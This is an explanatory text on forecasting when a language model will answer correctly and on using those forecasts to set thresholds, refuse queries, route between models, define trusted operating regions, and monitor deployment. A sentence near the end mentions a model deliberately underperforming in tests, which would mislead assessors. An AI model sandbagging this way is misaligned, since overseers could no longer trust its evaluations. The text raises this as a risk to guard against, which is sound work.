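Suppose a correct answer gains B and a wrong one costs L, both compared with not using the model. If the chance of a correct answer is p, using the model gains pB − (1 − p)L on average. This is above zero when

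p > L/(B + L)

For example, an insurance office might save $1 of a clerk's time with each correct answer and lose $9 correcting each wrong one. With B = 1 and L = 9, the threshold is 9/10, or 0.9. If a wrong answer cost $99, the threshold would be 0.99. The threshold falls if the clerk, answering instead, would get some of the same questions wrong, because the model's errors then cost less by comparison.

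### A batch of 1,000 questions

In this invented batch, two assessors forecast whether the office's model will answer correctly. One is calibrated and the other is overconfident about most questions.

| Questions | True chance of success | Calibrated forecast | Overconfident forecast | Result of using the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 routine | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 392 − 8 × 9 = +$320 |
| 300 moderate | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 240 − 60 × 9 = −$300 |
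| 200 hard | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 120 − 80 × 9 = −$600 |
| 100 very hard | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 20 − 80 × 9 = −$700 |

With the calibrated assessor, the office uses the model only for routine questions and gains $320. With the overconfident one, it also uses the model for moderate questions and gains only $20. Using the model for every question would lose $1,280. Both assessors rank the questions in the same order, so they have the same AUROC and differ only in calibration.

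Calibration isn't enough either. With a calibrated but constant forecast of 0.77, the office would never use the model and would gain nothing.

The 0.9 threshold has to apply to each question, or at least to each group of similar questions, rather than to the average of a mixed set. The 700 routine and moderate questions have an average success rate of 90.3%, but the office barely breaks even on them because the losses on the moderate questions offset most of the profit on the routine ones.

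### Refusing before the model runs

In *Reject Before You Run*, Zhou, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2022) tried refusing questions before GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, answered them. The task was to tidy spreadsheet entries, for instance by putting dates or email addresses into one format. Their assessor was a random forest of 100 trees. Its inputs were GPT-3's size and simple facts about the prompt's text, such as whether an entry contained an @ sign or began with a digit.

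The assessor had an AUROC of 0.916 across four sizes of GPT-3. GPT-3's confidence in its own answers had a slightly higher AUROC, 0.929, but was available only after the model had run. The test was lenient because the training and test entries came from the same collection.

The researchers then rejected every query with a forecast chance of success below 1%. This removed 5,340 queries, about a fifth of the total. The model had failed on 5,114 of them, which was 46% of its 11,118 failures, and had answered the other 226 correctly. A threshold this low can save computing, but 31% of the remaining answers were still wrong, so they aren't safe to use unchecked.

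Whether rejecting queries saves money depends on how well calibrated the lowest predictions are. If a run costs c, a correct answer is worth B, and a wrong answer does no further harm, running the model is worthwhile when the probability of a correct answer, p, is greater than c/B. A 1% threshold therefore suits answers worth 100 times the cost of a run. But GPT-3 correctly answered 4.2% of the queries rejected for having a predicted success rate below 1%. If all runs cost the same, the 226 correct answers lost would be worth 22,600 runs, over four times the number saved. Rejecting these queries saves money only if a correct answer is worth less than about 24 runs.

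### Scoring a model and its assessor together

*PredictaBoard* measures how many questions a model can answer at a required accuracy after an assessor has screened out the riskiest. The method sorts the questions by forecast, rejects those with the lowest forecasts first, and plots the accuracy on the remaining questions against the share rejected. This plot is called an *accuracy-rejection curve*. The ten invented items that illustrated AUROC give these values:

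| Items kept | A–J | A–I | A–H | A–G | A–F | A–E | A–D | A–C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share rejected | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% |
| Accuracy on the rest | 60% | 67% | 75% | 71% | 83% | 80% | 75% | 100% |

The *predictably valid region* is the largest share of questions that can be kept while meeting the required accuracy. In the example, it is 60% of the questions for a required accuracy of 80%, and 30% for 90%.

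A weaker model can have a larger region than a stronger one. Suppose one model is right 85% of the time, but its assessor can't separate its successes from its failures. Using the assessor to reject questions is then no better than rejecting them at random, so accuracy stays at 85% and the model has no region at 90%. Another model is right only 70% of the time, but its assessor can select 60% of all the questions, and the model is right on 95% of those. Its region at 90% therefore covers at least 60% of the questions.

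*PredictaBoard* paired each of 41 language models with 12 assessors, for a total of 492 pairs. The best AUROCs were near 0.7. The regions shrank sharply when the required accuracy rose to 90%, and almost vanished above 95%. They were also smaller on the new benchmark, BBH. The models date from early 2025 or before. A stronger model would have larger regions even with an equally poor assessor, because it makes fewer errors.

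The curve is also somewhat optimistic because researchers draw it after seeing all the results, while an operator has to fix a threshold before the questions arrive. *CUSP* (2026), a paper on uncertainty in groups of AI agents, therefore notes that a good score on such curves doesn't show that a refusal policy works.

### Forecasts in a hospital

*Deployment-Centered Evaluation* (Unell, Fuentes and colleagues, 2026) studies a language-model assistant in live use within an academic medical center's patient-record system. Users can rate its answers with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Before the assistant answers, an assessor predicts whether the user will reject the answer.

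The researchers tested the assessor on 19 weeks of feedback, retraining it each week on everything collected so far. Its AUROC was 0.719. The next table shows how different thresholds would have affected the 427 answers rated in that period.

| Flag if the rejection score is above | Rejected answers flagged (of 168) | Accepted answers flagged (of 259) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.83 | 22 | 3 |
| 0.57 | 80 | 55 |
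| 0.37 | 138 | 125 |
| 0.10 | 167 | 248 |

If the hospital withheld the answers flagged at the strictest threshold, it would rarely deprive anyone of a useful one. But users would still reject 36% of the remaining answers, compared with 39% without the assessor. The most lenient threshold catches all but one of the rejected answers by flagging 97% of all answers, so users would soon learn to ignore the warning. These effects are estimated from past feedback rather than measured by withholding answers or showing warnings.

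Users can reject an answer for reasons other than error. In cardiology, physicians rejected nine of ten answers and nurse practitioners rejected one of 40, apparently because physicians expected more clinical detail. The assessor's AUROC was about 0.62 with only the question's text, but it performed much better when given the user's role and department and the model that would answer. A demand profile of the question therefore leaves out important information for predicting whether an answer will be useful.

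### Choosing among models

An operator with several models can use forecasts to decide which of them should answer, a practice called *routing*. Song, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *IRT-Router*, forecast the success of 20 models with a multidimensional item response model whose question parameters come from an embedding of the text. The router then picks the model with the highest score:

score = α × (chance of success) − β × (cost)

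The weights α and β add up to 1. Costs are relative to GPT-4o, the most expensive of the 20 models, so GPT-4o's cost is 1 and DeepSeek-Chat's is 0.028. With α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, GPT-4o beats DeepSeek-Chat only if its forecast is at least 24 percentage points higher. The table gives the results for these weights.

| Method | Familiar benchmarks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| IRT-Router | 80.67% for $0.42 | 87.12% for $0.14 |
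| Always GPT-4o | 77.53% for $12.93 | 84.90% for $5.30 |
| Always Ministral 8B, a small model | 48.70% for $0.31 | 59.83% for $0.11 |

The router was more accurate than GPT-4o at about a thirtieth of the cost. However, DeepSeek-Chat alone scored about 81% on the training questions, so much of the saving may come from having a cheap, strong model among the router's options. The main results omit a comparison with always using DeepSeek-Chat, which would show how much the predictions add.

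Wang, White and colleagues at the company Fastino Labs made this kind of comparison for six commercial routers in 14 settings in *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided* (2026). They used 800 questions from 17 benchmarks. Their baseline chose at random between Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Opus 5, in proportions that made it cost the same as the router. The routers were less accurate than this baseline in all 14 settings, by 1.0 to 10.5 percentage points, though the smallest gap was within the margin of error.

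Choosing two good models mattered more than deciding which questions to send to each. Gemini was only 1.6 points less accurate than Opus overall and cost 96% less, so even a perfect router had little to gain. Routing also requires a different forecast from the one that tells a user whether to rely on a model. Under the Rasch model, sending a question of difficulty d to a model of ability θ₁ instead of a cheaper one of ability θ₂ raises the chance of success by

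σ(θ₁ − d) − σ(θ₂ − d)

If the stronger model has an ability of 2 and the weaker one 0, the stronger model is 46 percentage points more likely to answer correctly at difficulty 1, halfway between their abilities, but only 10 points more likely at difficulty 4, where both will probably fail. In Wang and colleagues' data, overall accuracy was 6.3 points lower when the hardest fifth of the questions went to the stronger model than when the next-hardest fifth did.

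They nevertheless argue that the stronger model should attempt the hardest questions, because users would prefer that, and they propose scoring routers partly on how often they send those questions to it. They acknowledge that this is a judgment, and it seems reasonable if a good attempt is useful even when it fails. But if wrong answers do harm, then under the threshold rule neither model should answer and the question should go to a person.

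Other recent routers describe questions by named features, much as ADeLe does. *SeLMRoute* (2026) uses 16, including the type of reasoning and the knowledge required, and *VDAR-Router* (2026) has a language model analyze a question's difficulty in seven respects, such as coding and knowledge retrieval. Such profiles help choose between models only if the models have different strengths. Wang and colleagues found little sign of such differences among 26 recent models. Describing each model by eight dimensions of strengths in addition to its overall ability lowered the average log-loss only from 0.27 to 0.24.

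Companies including Microsoft and OpenRouter already run commercial routers, which assess each question and then send it to a model. A router doesn't have to estimate the chance of success, though, and one of the six sorts questions by category instead. Zhou and colleagues list routing, refusal in advance and safe operating areas as applications that ADeLe makes possible, not as existing uses.

### Defining a region where a model may be trusted

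An operator can decide in advance which kinds of questions the model will handle, instead of relying on a forecast for each one. The insurance office might use the model only for car damage claims that are written in English and score no higher than 2 on any ADeLe scale. Staff can understand such a rule, and the office can test it directly without assuming that the assessor is calibrated.

The office would choose the region using one set of graded questions, then test it on a new random sample of real claims from inside the region. If the true failure rate is f, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent questions is (1 − f)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a perfect record at 95% confidence:

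f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 300 this is 0.01, so a model that answers all 300 questions correctly could still have a failure rate of about 1%. The table shows how many questions the office would need to rule out a given failure rate, depending on how many failures it saw.

| Failure rate to rule out | No failures | One failure | Two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
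| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |

With B = 1 and L = 9, a failure rate below 10% is enough, and 29 successes in a row would show that. If a wrong answer cost $999, the office would have to show that the failure rate is below 0.1%, which takes about 3,000 graded answers.

These numbers hold only if the office chooses the region before the test. Suppose it tests 300 questions in each of 20 regions, all with a true failure rate of 1%. There is a 63% chance that at least one region will show no failures by luck. The grading also has to be more reliable than the model. A grader with a 2% error rate, like ADeLe's, would report about six failures in 300 answers even if all of them were correct.

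A region can pass the test even if the model usually fails on a rare kind of question within it. Performance can also fall steeply at the edge of a region. In *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) had 17 open models grade students' short science answers, then divided the answers into fifths by how hard they were to grade. On one of the two datasets, OpenChat-3.5 graded 67% of the second-hardest fifth correctly but only 13% of the hardest.

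Part of that drop results from the method, because the researchers estimated difficulty from the same models' results. A school also couldn't calculate the difficulty of a new answer this way, and would have to use features it can observe beforehand. One of the most informative features was how closely the student's answer matched the reference answer in meaning, but on the other dataset this correlated with difficulty at only −0.30. A region based on this feature would include many answers that are hard to grade.

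### What can go wrong after deployment

Forecasts get worse on questions unlike those the assessor learned from, as ADeLe's did on new benchmarks. An operator can reduce the risk of relying on a bad forecast by refusing questions whose demand profile is unlike any in the assessor's training data, even if the predicted chance of a correct answer is high.

An assessor can have a low ECE and still make costly errors near the threshold. Suppose its forecasts are perfect for 900 of 1,000 questions, but it forecasts 0.92 for the other 100, whose true chance of success is 0.72. The ECE is only 0.02, yet the insurance office would use the model for all 100 and lose $180 on them. If the forecast were 0.50 and the true chance 0.30, the ECE would be the same but the error would cost nothing, because the office wouldn't use the model for those questions anyway. The office should check the success rate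 for forecasts just above its threshold as well as the average error.

Model updates are another problem, because an assessor learns the strengths and weaknesses of one version. Song and colleagues tested their forecasts on Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was not in their training data, and the AUROC was only 0.62 even though the questions came from familiar benchmarks. An operator can keep a few hundred graded questions, rerun them after each update, and retrain the assessor if the results change.

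Users also change what they ask. Staff who see the model handle simple claims well may start giving it complicated ones, and the old success rate will no longer apply. Refusals make this harder to notice, because nobody finds out whether the model would have answered the refused questions correctly. Running the model on a small random share of the refused questions, and having a person check the answers before anyone uses them, would provide an estimate of how often it gets such questions right.

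Voluntary feedback is a poor substitute for such checks. Users of the hospital assistant rated only 1.6% of interactions, and Unell and colleagues found that nurses gave feedback much more often than residents, even though residents used the assistant frequently. An assessor trained on these ratings may fit the nurses' needs better than the residents'.

A model that deliberately underperformed in tests would also give the assessor misleading results to learn from.

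Regularly checking a random sample of answers can reveal many of these problems, whatever their cause. Suppose the failure rate inside the office's region is 1%, and a clerk checks 200 random answers each month. If the office investigates whenever the clerk finds five or more failures, it will raise a false alarm in about 5% of months. If the failure rate rises to 5%, the office has a 97% chance of noticing within a month.
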